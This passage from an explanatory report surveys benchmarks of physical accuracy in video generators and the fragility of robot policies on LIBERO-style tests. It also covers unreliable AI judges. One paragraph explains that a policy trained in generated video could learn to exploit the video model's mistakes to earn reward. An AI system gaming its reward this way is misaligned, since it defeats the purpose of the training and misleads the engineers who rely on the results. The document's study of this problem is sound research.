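Commercial video generators learn from vast amounts of ordinary footage, unlike the orbit and pendulum models in the previous section, which learned from simulations that followed a few short equations. Companies increasingly market these generators as world models, and their clips can pass for real recordings at a glance, but objects in the clips often do things that real objects can't. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent generators. All six scored around 0.8 out of 1 on a standard test of visual quality, but none scored above 0.42 on a test of mechanics.

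### Objects that float, vanish or change size

*WorldModelBench* (2025) groups the common errors by the five laws they break: objects start moving although nothing pushes them, solid objects bend or stretch for no reason, liquids flow unnaturally, objects pass through each other, and heavy things float. *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also lists objects that vanish or have the wrong size.

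In generated clips shown by Thozhiyoor and colleagues, a third ball appears beside two falling ones, pendulums swing to the middle and hover there, and a ball that should knock a wooden block forward jumps on top of it. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows a piece of ice that sprays water without any visible cause and then grows as it melts.

Other errors are much harder to see. Two blocks of the same material, released together on identical ramps, should reach the bottom together whatever they weigh. Their acceleration is g(sin θ − μ cos θ), which depends on gravity g, the slope θ and the friction coefficient μ, but not on mass. In one generated clip the two blocks arrive at different times, an error that a viewer who saw only one of them would have no reason to suspect.

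### Comparing a clip with a real recording

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced the Physics-IQ benchmark in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* The benchmark gives a model the start of a filmed event and compares the model's continuation with what really happened. The researchers filmed 66 scenes, including a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle and a kettlebell dropped on a pillow. They recorded each one twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second clips. A model receives up to the first three seconds of a clip, or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a text description that does not reveal the outcome. It then generates the next five seconds.

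Software compares the two versions by marking every pixel that changes from one frame to the next, then dividing the number that changed in both videos by the number that changed in either. This ratio measures whether things moved in the right place when calculated over the whole clip, and also whether they moved at the right time when calculated frame by frame. A weighted version compares how much movement there was in each place, and a fourth measure compares the pixels' values directly. The researchers scaled the combined score so that a second real take of the same scene would get 100 per cent.

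The test covered six models in eight configurations. Google's VideoPoet scored highest, at 29.5 per cent, when it received several frames. OpenAI's Sora, which received only one, scored lowest, at 10 per cent. The scores were unrelated to how realistic the videos looked.

One drawback of this method is that a recording shows only one outcome. If the description leaves open how hard a hand will push a ball, a clip can differ from the recording without breaking any law. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, a team that includes two of the original researchers, audited the benchmark and found this kind of problem often. Of the 198 clips used for testing, 69 had descriptions that were vague, incomplete or wrong. In 59, the real recording contained movement that had nothing to do with the experiment, so a model lost points for failing to predict it. (The paper says that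 these problems affect 57.6 per cent of clips, but its own counts, with an overlap of 20, give 54.5.)

The audit also replaced the scoring formula, which had given some scenes more weight than others. When Rädsch and colleagues ran six newer models through both versions of the benchmark, the rank correlation between the two orderings was only 0.46, which means that about four of the 15 pairs of models swapped places. Small differences on the original benchmark are therefore weak evidence of which model is better at physics.

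### Asking experts to mark faults

Zhang and colleagues asked people what was wrong with each generated clip, so they did not need a matching outcome. They started with 2,486 real videos that show a clear physical process. Most are third-person footage of processes such as melting, collisions and reflections, and the rest are first-person recordings of people working in kitchens. They gave five generators the opening frame and a caption for each video, and the generators produced their own versions.

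The researchers recruited 90 annotators with degrees in science or engineering and trained them in six sessions. Two annotators examined each clip independently, and a senior annotator then settled any disagreement. For every fault they recorded the time to a tenth of a second, the type, the severity and an explanation. These are the percentages of clips in which they found at least one fault:

| Generator | Third-person | First-person |
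|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8 | 96.4 |
| Sora 2 | 79.2 | 96.6 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4 | 97.5 |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3 | 83.5 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1 | 92.0 |
| All five | 83.3 | 93.5 |

Breaks in continuity over time were among the most common faults in both third-person and first-person clips. The other most common faults were materials that changed in impossible ways in third-person clips and objects that failed to persist in first-person ones. Wan 2.2, an open model, did worse than three commercial models on third-person clips but best of all on first-person ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that commercial developers favour cinematic quality, which may do little to improve shaky first-person footage of hands.

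These figures apply to scenes chosen because physics matters in them, so a generated landscape would probably do much better. A single fault fails a clip, and the average clip had between one and two faults, with an average severity of a little over 3 out of 5. The experts marked only generated clips, so we can't tell how often they would have reported a fault in real footage.

### Measuring the motion itself

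A third approach tracks the objects in a clip and checks their movement against an equation. But a generated video has no reliable scale. Without knowing whether a ball fell one metre or two, or whether the clip runs at normal speed, nobody can check the ball's acceleration in metres per second squared.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues solve this by putting two objects in the same scene and checking only the relation between them. The period of a pendulum is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is its length. If one string is four times as long as the other, the longer pendulum should take twice as long to swing, whatever the camera distance or frame rate. The score for a clip is

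S = 1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|)

where a is the measured ratio of the periods and b is the ratio that the law requires. A perfect pair scores 1. If both pendulums swing at the same rate, a is 1, b is 2, and S is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

The benchmark covers eight phenomena and has 529 scenes, some of them edited versions of the same recording with a new background. Each generator receives the first frame of a scene and a text prompt. A clip scores zero if the objects do not make even the basic expected movement, such as falling when dropped. Some of the average scores were:

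| Source of the video | All eight phenomena | Sliding blocks | Pendulums | Balls hitting blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Wan 2.2 (14 billion parameters) | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Wan 2.2 (5 billion) | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Cosmos 2.5 (14 billion) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
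| Cosmos 2.5 (2 billion) | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The scores in the pendulum column are worse than they look. A generator that always drew two properly swinging pendulums but ignored their lengths would score about 0.67 when one string is four times as long as the other, and more when the lengths are closer. No generator scored that high. The low averages must therefore come largely from clips in which the pendulums hardly swing, or in which the software loses track of them because they deform or disappear. Thozhiyoor and colleagues acknowledge that they do not automatically separate these visual breakdowns from physics errors.

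*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends measurement beyond mechanics to optics, liquids, melting, magnetism and surface tension. Eight models each generated four clips for each of the benchmark's 40 tasks, 1,280 in all, from a starting picture and a text prompt.

The free-fall task shows how the scoring works. A ball released from rest falls a distance proportional to the square of the time, so after one, two and three equal intervals it has fallen 1, 4 and 9 units. The distances covered within the intervals are therefore in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5. Software tracks the ball, measures these distances as d₁, d₂ and d₃, and calculates the error

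e = √{ [ (d₂/3d₁ − 1)² + (d₃/5d₁ − 1)² ] / 2 }

The score for this measure is 1/(1 + e/0.1), so an error of 0.1 halves it.

Suppose the ball in a clip covers 20, 40 and 60 pixels in successive intervals. Starting from 20, the law requires 20, 60 and 100. The error is √[(0.33² + 0.40²)/2], or about 0.37, and the score is about 0.21. A separate measure checks whether the ball accelerates steadily. This ball can get full marks there, because it covers 20 more pixels in each interval than in the one before. With full marks, the average of the two measures gives a physics score of about 61 out of 100, even though the ball moves as if it had been thrown downwards rather than dropped.

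A clip's final score also includes a consistency score from an AI model, which checks whether the necessary objects and events stay visible. Consistency makes up 15 per cent of the final score and physics 85 per cent, but a clip gets no physics points if its consistency score is below 80. Every free-fall clip met this threshold, yet the eight models' final scores for free fall averaged only 26.6. Consistency contributed at least 12 of those points, so the average physics score was about 14 to 17 out of 100.

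Across all 40 tasks, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 scored highest, at 57.8, and CogVideoX1.5-5B lowest, at 18.8. These totals are useful for ranking models, but some tasks are scored much more strictly than others. The tolerance for a reflected laser beam is 90 degrees, so a beam that leaves the mirror 45 degrees off course still gets two-thirds of the marks for its angle. In another task, a board tilts until two blocks slide off it, and a video in which the blocks never move still gets 70 out of 100 for physics. Scores of 96 for reflection and 30 for free fall therefore don't prove that a model reproduces light three times as well as gravity.

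Chen and colleagues' benchmark is broader still, with 600 prompts and 46 measures, 25 of them about physics. Six generators made each scene twice, once from text alone and once from text with a starting picture. Average scores across the four groups of physical measures ranged from 31 out of 100, for SANA-Video 2.0 with a starting picture, to 46, for Seedance 2.5 with text alone. Scores were lowest for mechanics and conservation laws, ranging from 18.7 to 30.0. Seedance 2.5 scored 92 for following instructions in the same text-only clips, so it usually showed what the prompt asked for but got the physics wrong.

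When given a starting picture, MiniMax H3 followed instructions better and produced better-looking video, but its score for mechanics and conservation fell from 25.3 to 20.1.

### Automatic judges miss what people see

Measuring whether a video obeys the laws of physics requires a separate procedure for each phenomenon, and experts are slow and expensive. Many researchers therefore use an AI model that accepts video to judge the clips instead, but the evidence suggests that these models are not yet good enough at the task.

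Thozhiyoor and colleagues showed four such models a mixture of correct videos and simulated ones that broke a specific law, and asked them to pass or fail each one. Gemini 3 Flash did best, judging about two-thirds correctly (67 per cent in the paper's summary, 66.1 in its results), where guessing would get about half right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.5 per cent and the largest Qwen model exactly 50. Gemini 3 Flash judged 90 per cent of the spring videos correctly, but fewer than half of those in which a solid and a hollow cylinder rolled down a ramp.

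People detect these faults better than AI models do, but not reliably. Zhang and colleagues showed 16 untrained viewers a mix of real clips and generated clips with clear faults, and asked whether each looked physically realistic. Each judge's score was the percentage of real clips accepted minus the percentage of faulty clips accepted. A perfect judge would score 100, and random guessing would score zero. Depending on the generator, viewers scored 25 to 37 on third-person clips and 48 to 62 on first-person ones. The best AI judges scored only 19 on third-person clips and 10 on first-person ones. Gemini 3 Pro missed about 74 per cent of the faulty third-person clips and 90 per cent of the faulty first-person ones. When Gemini 3.1 Pro examined the melting ice, it reported a problem with a shadow that did not exist.

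Part of the reason is that AI judges can be too lenient. Chen and colleagues found that an AI judge gave the top mark in 73.7 per cent of cases, compared with 15.5 per cent for measurements of the same physical properties. The correlation with human ratings was 0.14 for the judge and 0.84 for the measurements. The 0.84 may be slightly too high, because the researchers also used human ratings to choose some of their measuring software's settings. A benchmark that relies only on an AI judge will probably make generators look much better at physics than they are.

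Human judgment is also an imprecise standard. In Gao and colleagues' study, two people comparing a pair of clips agreed on which was more physically correct, or that the clips were equal, in only 57 per cent of cases. The measurements agreed with a person in 52 per cent of cases, and an AI model judging the clips directly did so in 43 per cent. For subtle errors, it may make more sense to rely on the equation than on a viewer's judgment.

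### Learning a rule or copying the nearest case

Most explanations begin with what the models learn. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 200 papers in *From Generation to Simulation* and argue that current world models sample from the visual patterns in their training data, whereas a physics simulator calculates how a state changes. *World Models* (2026) concludes that video generators capture regularities that accompany physics, such as things usually falling down, without enforcing any physical law. Zhang and colleagues add that training rewards clips for resembling real footage, and that internet video has a lot of cinematic editing and few clear views of one object acting on another.

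A text prompt makes it even harder to know what a model has learned. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if a prompt describes an apple falling from a tree, the apple in the video may fall because the model represents gravity or only because the prompt described the fall.

Kang, Yue and colleagues removed most of these complications in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024). They trained video models from scratch on simulated clips of simple shapes that moved at constant speed, collided or followed a parabola. Because they had made the clips, they knew how each one should continue and could choose what to leave out of training.

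The models were almost perfect on new clips with object sizes and speeds in the same range as the training clips. With sizes or speeds outside that range, errors were roughly ten times as large, and neither more training clips nor larger models closed the gap. The models did learn to handle new combinations of familiar objects. As the researchers added more kinds of combination to the training data, the share of physically implausible clips fell from 67 to 10 per cent.

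Kang and colleagues then examined how the models failed. In one test, they trained a model on fast balls moving in both directions and gave it the opening frames of a slow one. Sometimes the slow ball reversed direction. In another, all the balls in the training data were one colour and all the squares were another. When the researchers started a clip with a ball in the squares' colour, the model turned it into a square. The models seemed to copy the closest training example, and they gave most weight to colour, then size, then speed, and least to shape.

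This could explain why objects in commercial clips change shape halfway through, although the experiment used toy videos and much smaller models. It is also consistent with the results from the orbit model, which predicted the motion of planets well but did not apply Newton's law to new tasks. A generator trained on videos of millions of falling objects may be able to produce ordinary scenes by copying, without using the law of gravity, but copying would work less well for unusual scenes.

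### Larger and newer generators

Later evidence on scale is mixed. Thozhiyoor and colleagues write that a larger network does not improve physical consistency, but their table shows some improvement with size. The larger version of Wan 2.2 scored twice as high as the smaller one and did better on seven of the eight phenomena. The larger Cosmos model scored 0.20, up from 0.15 for the smaller one, but did worse on three phenomena. The two Wan models also differ in frame rate, so size may not be the only reason for the gain. The data support the narrower claim that scale doesn't help with everything. Every model scored below 0.1 when balls had to hit blocks.

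The case for progress is clearest in Gao and colleagues' results, where the three highest-scoring models, Seedance 2.5, MiniMax H3 and Cosmos 3 Super, all came out in 2026. Here are some of the scores, with two older models for comparison:

| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Wan 2.2 | CogVideoX1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water level in connected vessels | 97 | 98 | 93 | 94 |
| Reflection of a laser beam | 96 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
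| Water level as floating ice melts | 96 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free fall | 30 | 26 | 23 | 18 |
| Collision of two equal balls | 25 | 26 | 15 | 8 |
| Average of all 40 tasks | 58 | 55 | 36 | 19 |

Seedance 2.5 has nearly solved some tasks on which older models scored zero. Every model does well on connected vessels, perhaps because the water only has to stay level. Yet the newest models have improved surprisingly little on basic problems such as falling and colliding balls. Newer models are not always better overall, either. LingBot-Video, also from 2026, averaged 32, below Wan 2.2.

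Training for a particular skill can improve performance on one task and worsen it on others. VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of Wan 2.2 trained further on visual reasoning tasks, improved from 0 to 96 on laser reflection but fell from 86 to 0 on a bouncing ball. Its overall average rose by only two points.

Chen and colleagues tested two generations of the same model, Wan 2.1 and Wan 2.2. The score for following text instructions rose from 65 to 73 in the newer version. The average physics score fell from 36.8 to 35.2 with text alone, but rose from 36.7 to 38.3 with a starting picture. Improving how a model's videos look and how well they match instructions doesn't automatically improve their physics, so developers may have to work on physics separately.

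### Robots in generated worlds

A robot trained or tested in generated video may learn from errors that a film-maker could discard, such as a floating cup. In *Robotic Video World Models*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain why engineers want to use such video anyway. Real trials require robots, space and people to reset the scene. Ordinary physics simulators are cheaper, but someone has to build every object in them, and they handle cloth and other soft materials badly. A video model can start from a photograph of a real kitchen and generate what the robot's cameras would record after each movement. Engineers use these models to produce training demonstrations, train policies by trial and error, compare policies and test plans before a robot carries them out.

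Mei and colleagues are optimistic in suggesting that video models can replace real trials without making the evaluation less reliable, since they also list objects that appear, disappear or deform among the main obstacles. Suppose a robot closes its gripper just beside a cup. Most footage of a gripper closing near a cup probably ends with the cup lifted, so a model that copies the most similar footage might show the robot lifting the cup anyway. The generated trial would then count as a success, even though the same movement on a real robot would leave the cup on the table.

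Robots also tend to need the kinds of video in which generators make more errors. Many robots carry cameras on the head or wrist, which record first-person video. Zhang and colleagues found more faults per clip in first-person than in third-person video for all five generators, although the difference for Sora 2 was tiny. Chen and colleagues grouped prompts that involve robots, hidden objects, clutter or a moving camera. The average physics score on these prompts was about 7 per cent lower than on simpler ones when generators had only text, and 11 per cent lower when they had a starting picture.

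Deciding whether the robot succeeded is also difficult. A conventional simulator stores the position of every object, so software can check whether the cup is on the shelf. Wang and colleagues found that only 6 of 163 systems let a user query the state or physical properties of individual objects while the model runs. With the rest, a person or an AI judge has to decide from the pictures, and AI judges often accept impossible events.

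Trials run in generated video can still be informative. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team adapted the Veo video generator to respond to a robot's movement commands. The team used it to test eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, and checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The generated trials gave a good indication of which versions would perform better and which changes to a scene, such as new objects or a new background, would harm performance most.

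This result concerns the relative performance of policies, which is easier to predict than their success rates. If three policies succeed in 40, 50 and 60 per cent of generated trials and in 60, 70 and 80 per cent of real ones, the generated trials rank the policies correctly but underestimate every success rate by 20 points. An engineer could use those trials to choose the best policy, but not to tell a customer how often it will work. The real trials are also too few to settle the order of two policies that differ by a few points, since 1,600 trials spread evenly come to 200 for each policy.

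Training a policy inside generated video is riskier than testing one there. In reinforcement learning, software tries many behaviours and strengthens those that earn a reward. If the generated video sometimes shows a cup rising after the gripper has missed it, that kind of miss earns a reward, and the policy may learn to do it more often. This can happen even if the video model ranks existing policies accurately, because those policies did not learn to exploit its mistakes.

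## Robot policies that fail when the scene changes slightly

Conventional physics simulators avoid the impossible events seen in generated video, but their results can still mislead if the test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes. This is true of LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks from 2023 that has become the standard test for vision-language-action models. Many models now complete more than 95 per cent of its tasks, but some of these high-scoring models fail almost every time when researchers move the camera or the target object.

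### Forty table-top tasks

Most studies use 40 LIBERO tasks, in four groups of ten:

- Spatial: a robot arm picks up a black bowl from one of ten places, such as the stove or the top of a cookie box, and puts it on a plate.
- Object: the arm puts one of ten groceries, such as butter or ketchup, in a basket.
- Goal: the arm does one of ten different jobs, such as opening a drawer or putting a wine bottle on a rack.
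- Long: the arm does a job that usually has two parts, such as putting a mug in the microwave and closing the door.

Engineers train a policy on demonstrations of these tasks and test it on the same tasks, usually from 50 starting arrangements each. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the tests use the same instruction, objects, surroundings and goal as training, and change only the starting positions, by amounts too small to notice. A policy could therefore score well by memorising one movement for each task.

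A policy can score highly even if it cannot read instructions. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) tested MINERVA, a policy with 540,000 parameters that receives a task number instead of a written instruction. It succeeded in 93.9 per cent of trials, compared with 96.7 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model about 14,000 times as large.

### Seven kinds of change

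Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, kept the LIBERO tasks but changed one thing at a time. They moved the external camera, started the arm in a different pose, reworded the instruction, altered the light, replaced the textures of the tabletop and background, degraded the images, or rearranged the objects. They tested ten policies without retraining them. The table gives success rates in per cent for four policies and the average fall for all ten in percentage points.

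| Change | OpenVLA-OFT with wrist camera | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA | Average fall, ten policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 95 | 94 | 95 | – |
| Camera position | 60 | 17 | 16 | 4 | 62 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37 | 44 | 7 | 50 | 60 |
| Image quality | 77 | 51 | 79 | 25 | 40 |
| Object layout | 77 | 72 | 70 | 34 | 30 |
| Light | 86 | 68 | 80 | 59 | 30 |
| Wording | 82 | 73 | 61 | 72 | 25 |
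| Background | 92 | 93 | 79 | 80 | 23 |

The four policies have nearly the same success rates on the original tasks, but after the camera moves their rates range from 4 to 60 per cent. Part of the difference arises because some policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist. The researchers moved only the outside camera, so those policies still had one familiar view. When the researchers replaced the outside camera's images with black frames, three policies still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of trials using only the wrist view.

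The benchmark's 10,030 altered tasks cover five levels of difficulty, although Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Leap-VLA* that their own policy succeeded in 80 per cent of the easiest tasks and 53 per cent of the hardest.

### One task and its variations

In the task "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", moving the camera puts the bottle in a different part of the image, and a policy that has linked places in the image to movements of the arm will reach for the wrong spot. Over all the LIBERO tasks, moving the camera lowered π0's score by 78 points. Making the light dimmer or brighter, which leaves the bottle in the same place in the image, lowered it by only 15 points. Sawada and Kasahara used rewordings of the instruction, such as "find the salad dressing, pick it up, and then place it into the basket". Most policies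 cope fairly well with rewording, but this doesn't necessarily show that they understand language.

Zhou and colleagues found otherwise when they altered this task further. They replaced the instruction with "xxx" or a string of random letters, and the arm still picked up the salad dressing. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. These are individual examples without counts, but Fei and colleagues got a similar result in a systematic test, in which they changed instructions to name another object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to go for the object from the original task.

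LIBERO-PRO also measures success after five kinds of change. Yang and colleagues list the official results, in per cent:

| Change | π0.5 | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the objects | 96.0 | 93.0 | 90.5 |
| Wording | 95.8 | 97.3 | 90.5 |
| Surroundings | 52.8 | 68.0 | 38.8 |
| Position of the objects | 20.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Goal | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Zhou and colleagues summarise their findings as a collapse from over 90 per cent to zero, but this is true only of new positions and new goals. They also write that the policies are severely sensitive to small changes in wording, which the table contradicts. The rewordings in LIBERO-Plus are harder because some add irrelevant words or describe an object instead of naming it. OpenVLA, the older model from which OpenVLA-OFT was adapted, succeeded in only 27 per cent of trials with those rewordings. A claim that a policy tolerates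 rewording is therefore hard to interpret without examples of the new wording.

### Recognising the scene and repeating the movement

These results suggest that the policies use the camera images to recognise a familiar scene and then largely repeat the movement they learned for it. If so, moving the target should do more harm than adding other objects. Fei and colleagues tested the two changes separately and found that, for five of the policies, extra objects made little difference, while moving the target caused a large drop in performance. When Zhou and colleagues moved the target by increasing distances, the arm kept reaching towards the old position. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the target was more than 0.2 of the simulator's units from its usual place, and π0.5, a newer version of π0 trained on more varied data, failed beyond about 0.4.

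When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, the policies' success fell almost to zero, which shows that they do not simply replay recorded movements. The instruction mattered much less. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one, and its performance fell substantially only on the Long tasks. If the image alone shows which trained task to perform, a policy can score highly in training without learning to use the instruction.

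A policy can also learn separate movements but fail to combine them. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, a policy could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but it failed when given a single instruction to do both.

Training data also explain why the arm reaches for a bottle that is not there. Yang and colleagues at the carmaker Leapmotor note that the demonstrations contain only successes, so they never include a case where the robot should do nothing. The team created 240 such episodes by pairing recorded scenes with instructions that mention an absent object, and labelled them "stay still". They trained the model on these episodes and also trained it to judge whether an instruction fits the scene. They report that the robot then stopped when the instruction did not fit, without doing worse on tasks it could complete.

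### Twenty-two changes at three strengths

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to faults inside the robot, such as late commands and wrong readings of the arm's position. It applied 22 changes at three strengths to all 40 tasks, with five runs of each combination. Seven policies succeeded in 79 to 97 per cent of unaltered runs, but their average success rates over all the altered runs were 40 to 63 per cent.

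π0.5 had the highest average, and these are some of its success rates:

| Change | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image out of focus | 72.5 | 27.0 | 0.0 |
| Motion blur | 65.0 | 34.5 | 0.5 |
| Camera shifted (up to 15 degrees and 5 cm) | 68.5 | 46.0 | 31.5 |
| Part of the image covered (10, 20 or 40%) | 62.0 | 45.0 | 21.5 |
| Commands delayed (1, 3 or 5 steps) | 72.5 | 63.5 | 35.0 |
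| Light brighter or dimmer | 74.0 | 75.0 | 74.5 |
| Instruction reworded | 71.0 | 70.5 | 68.5 |

In the first column, π0.5 succeeded in 97 per cent of unaltered runs, but only 60 to 76 per cent under each of the 22 mild changes. Even light image compression, which a person would hardly notice, reduced its success rate to 74.5 per cent. Oddly, the rate rose from 75.5 per cent with one stray object on the table to 93 per cent with five. Such a uniform loss across the mild changes suggests that the altered runs differed from the unaltered ones in some other way, which Chen and colleagues do not identify. The fall from 97 per cent may therefore overstate the harm done by the changes themselves. The differences between mild and strong versions are more trustworthy, and they show that π0.5 is very sensitive to blur and camera position but hardly at all to light.

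The benchmark also complicates the claim that policies ignore language. In one test, the researchers kept the original instruction and added an irrelevant clause. OpenVLA-OFT then succeeded in 0.5 per cent of runs and another policy, AVA-VLA, in 1.5 per cent, while the other five did about as well as under other mild changes. The extra clause could not have caused so many failures if OpenVLA-OFT ignored the words. The picture may usually be enough to determine the task, but unfamiliar text can still disrupt the movements.

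### Several changes at once

A real kitchen can differ from the training scenes in several ways at once. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 per cent of trials after a change in the light and 80 per cent after a change in the camera. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 72 per cent with both changes, which assumes that the two kinds of failure are unrelated and that the changes do not affect each other.

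Sawada and Kasahara checked this with matched trials. They chose ten starting arrangements for each of the 40 tasks and ran each arrangement with six changes applied one at a time: camera, light, starting pose, image quality, accuracy of the arm's movements, and wording. They then ran the same arrangements with all six changes together, at the same settings. They did this at three strengths for six policies, which took 8,400 altered runs per policy.

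For five of the six policies, arrangements that failed under one change tended to fail under others too, so more arrangements passed all six separate tests than multiplying the six success rates would suggest. For OpenVLA-OFT under mild changes, the difference was 4.6 percentage points. The sixth policy failed almost every time when all the changes were applied together.

Combining the changes altered many individual results. Under medium changes, 13.5 per cent of arrangements passed all six separate tests with OpenVLA-OFT but failed the combined one. Another 13.75 per cent failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. Because the two groups were almost equal in size, the combined success rate was close to the share of arrangements that passed all six separate tests, even though more than a quarter of the results changed. For VLA-JEPA, another of the policies, the combined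 success rate under medium changes was 11 percentage points below that share. Under mild changes, VLA-JEPA failed 13 per cent of combined tests, and three-quarters of those failures were in arrangements that had passed every separate test.

So the effects do not add up in any fixed way, and an engineer who wants to know how a policy copes with several changes has to test them together. But some of the changed results may be due to chance. Suppose a policy fails at random 5 per cent of the time, whatever the changes to the scene. It would fail at least one of six separate tests in about 26 per cent of arrangements (1 − 0.95⁶) and would then usually pass the combined test. About a quarter of the results would therefore seem to change even though the changes to the scene had no effect. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the experiment for the three policies that use random numbers, including VLA-JEPA,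 and the shares of changed results stayed within three points. But chance would also produce similar shares each time. The result for OpenVLA-OFT is less open to this objection because that policy does not use random numbers.

### More varied training and newer designs

Training on altered scenes can remove some of these weaknesses. Extra training on the benchmark's own data raised OpenVLA-OFT's overall success rate from 70 to 80 per cent on the LIBERO-Plus leaderboard, whose figures differ slightly from those in the original paper. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 56 to 93 per cent, but with a different starting pose it stayed at about 30 per cent.

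Newer policies also do much better. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, cite overall LIBERO-Plus scores of 85.7 per cent for π0.5 and 83.9 for VLANeXt. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a policy, built around a world model, that scores 87.8 per cent overall and 96.2 with a different starting pose, though new viewpoints and large rearrangements remain difficult. These scores need some caution because developers now aim to do well on the benchmark. VLANeXt's developers, for instance, tried many designs and kept the one that did best on LIBERO-Plus, so its score does not establish that it can handle changes outside the benchmark.

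Different designs also have different weaknesses. Yang and colleagues added a small vision network to their policy and trained it on robot video to recognise motion and depth. The policy succeeded in 77 per cent of trials with a moved camera and 68 per cent with a different starting pose, both better than the older policies without extra training. But it succeeded in only 54 per cent under altered light and 56 per cent with new backgrounds, which the older policies often handled well.

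The best evidence that narrow training is partly to blame comes from outside the LIBERO family. Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, built 80 tasks for a two-armed robot in simulated offices, studies and kitchens. They trained π0, π0.5 and a third policy, X-VLA, on 16,000 demonstrations with varied object positions and 20 wordings for each task. Half the demonstrations took place in cluttered scenes. The resulting policies were much less fragile:

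- Changes to the light, blur and small shifts of the image did no harm on average, and success even rose by 3 to 4 points.
- New textures and unfamiliar objects cost at most 1 point.
- Harder wordings, such as "the baked item" for bread, cost 6 to 8 points.
- Obstacles in the arm's path cost 9 to 13 points.

These policies depended more on the words than on the appearance of the scene, whereas Fei and colleagues found the opposite. However, Li and colleagues did not test a new camera angle, the change that reduced success most in LIBERO-Plus, and they blurred the images only slightly. Their policies also failed more often on the original tasks, where π0.5 succeeded in 70 per cent of uncluttered trials.

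In a smaller test on 12 of the tasks, Li and colleagues trained π0.5 separately on three sets of 8,000 demonstrations. With only uncluttered demonstrations, it succeeded in 71 per cent of uncluttered trials and 24 per cent of cluttered ones. With an equal mixture, it succeeded in 78 and 50 per cent, and with only cluttered demonstrations, in 67 and 55 per cent. Including cluttered demonstrations therefore more than doubled success in cluttered scenes, and the equal mixture did so without lowering success in uncluttered ones.

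### Rankings, clumsy successes and real robots

The best policy on the original tasks is often, but not always, the best on altered ones, so a buyer can't always rely on the original scores to choose between policies. In RoboPRO, π0.5 stayed ahead of π0, and π0 ahead of X-VLA, when Li and colleagues averaged the results for each kind of change. In LIBERO-MOR, the top two and bottom two policies kept their places, but GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, which had tied at 95 per cent, fell to 57 and 50 per cent. In LIBERO-Plus, π0 beat a variant called π0-fast by 94 to 86 per cent on the original tasks but lost to it by 54 to 62 per cent on the altered ones.

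A run can also count as a success even if the robot behaves clumsily or dangerously. Higham and colleagues show a run in which π0.5, with the camera moved, dropped a bowl and picked it up again. The run counted as a success because the bowl ended up on the plate. Li and colleagues therefore also count runs with collisions, in which the robot moves another object by more than a centimetre, tilts it noticeably, or keeps pressing on furniture with a force above 10 newtons. In cluttered scenes, π0.5 completed 61 per cent of its tasks, but only 48 per cent without a collision.

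It is still unclear how well these drops in simulated performance predict drops on real robots. Chen and colleagues leave tests on real robots to future work, and Sawada and Kasahara limit their conclusions to simulation. Yang and colleagues ran their policy on real robots, where it succeeded in 70 to 100 per cent of trials on seven tasks, but they kept the cameras in the same positions as in training. The Gemini Robotics team's trials in generated video are somewhat encouraging because they correctly predicted which changes to a scene would harm a real robot's performance most. But the team had adapted its video model to its own robot, so the result does not show how much a policy that drops 78 points in LIBERO would drop on a real robot.

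## Physical robots on long household tasks

Clearing up after dinner could take a robot 20 or more actions, such as opening the dishwasher, picking up a plate and fitting it into the rack. If the robot succeeds at each action 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and never recovers from a failure, it will finish a 20-action job in 36 per cent of attempts (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If it succeeds at each action 99 per cent of the time, it will finish in 82 per cent of attempts. To finish in 95 per cent of attempts, it would have to succeed at each action about 99.7 per cent of the time.

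Real robots can do better or worse than this calculation predicts. They sometimes recover from a failure, but a clumsy step can also make the next one harder.

### Slips that lead to further slips

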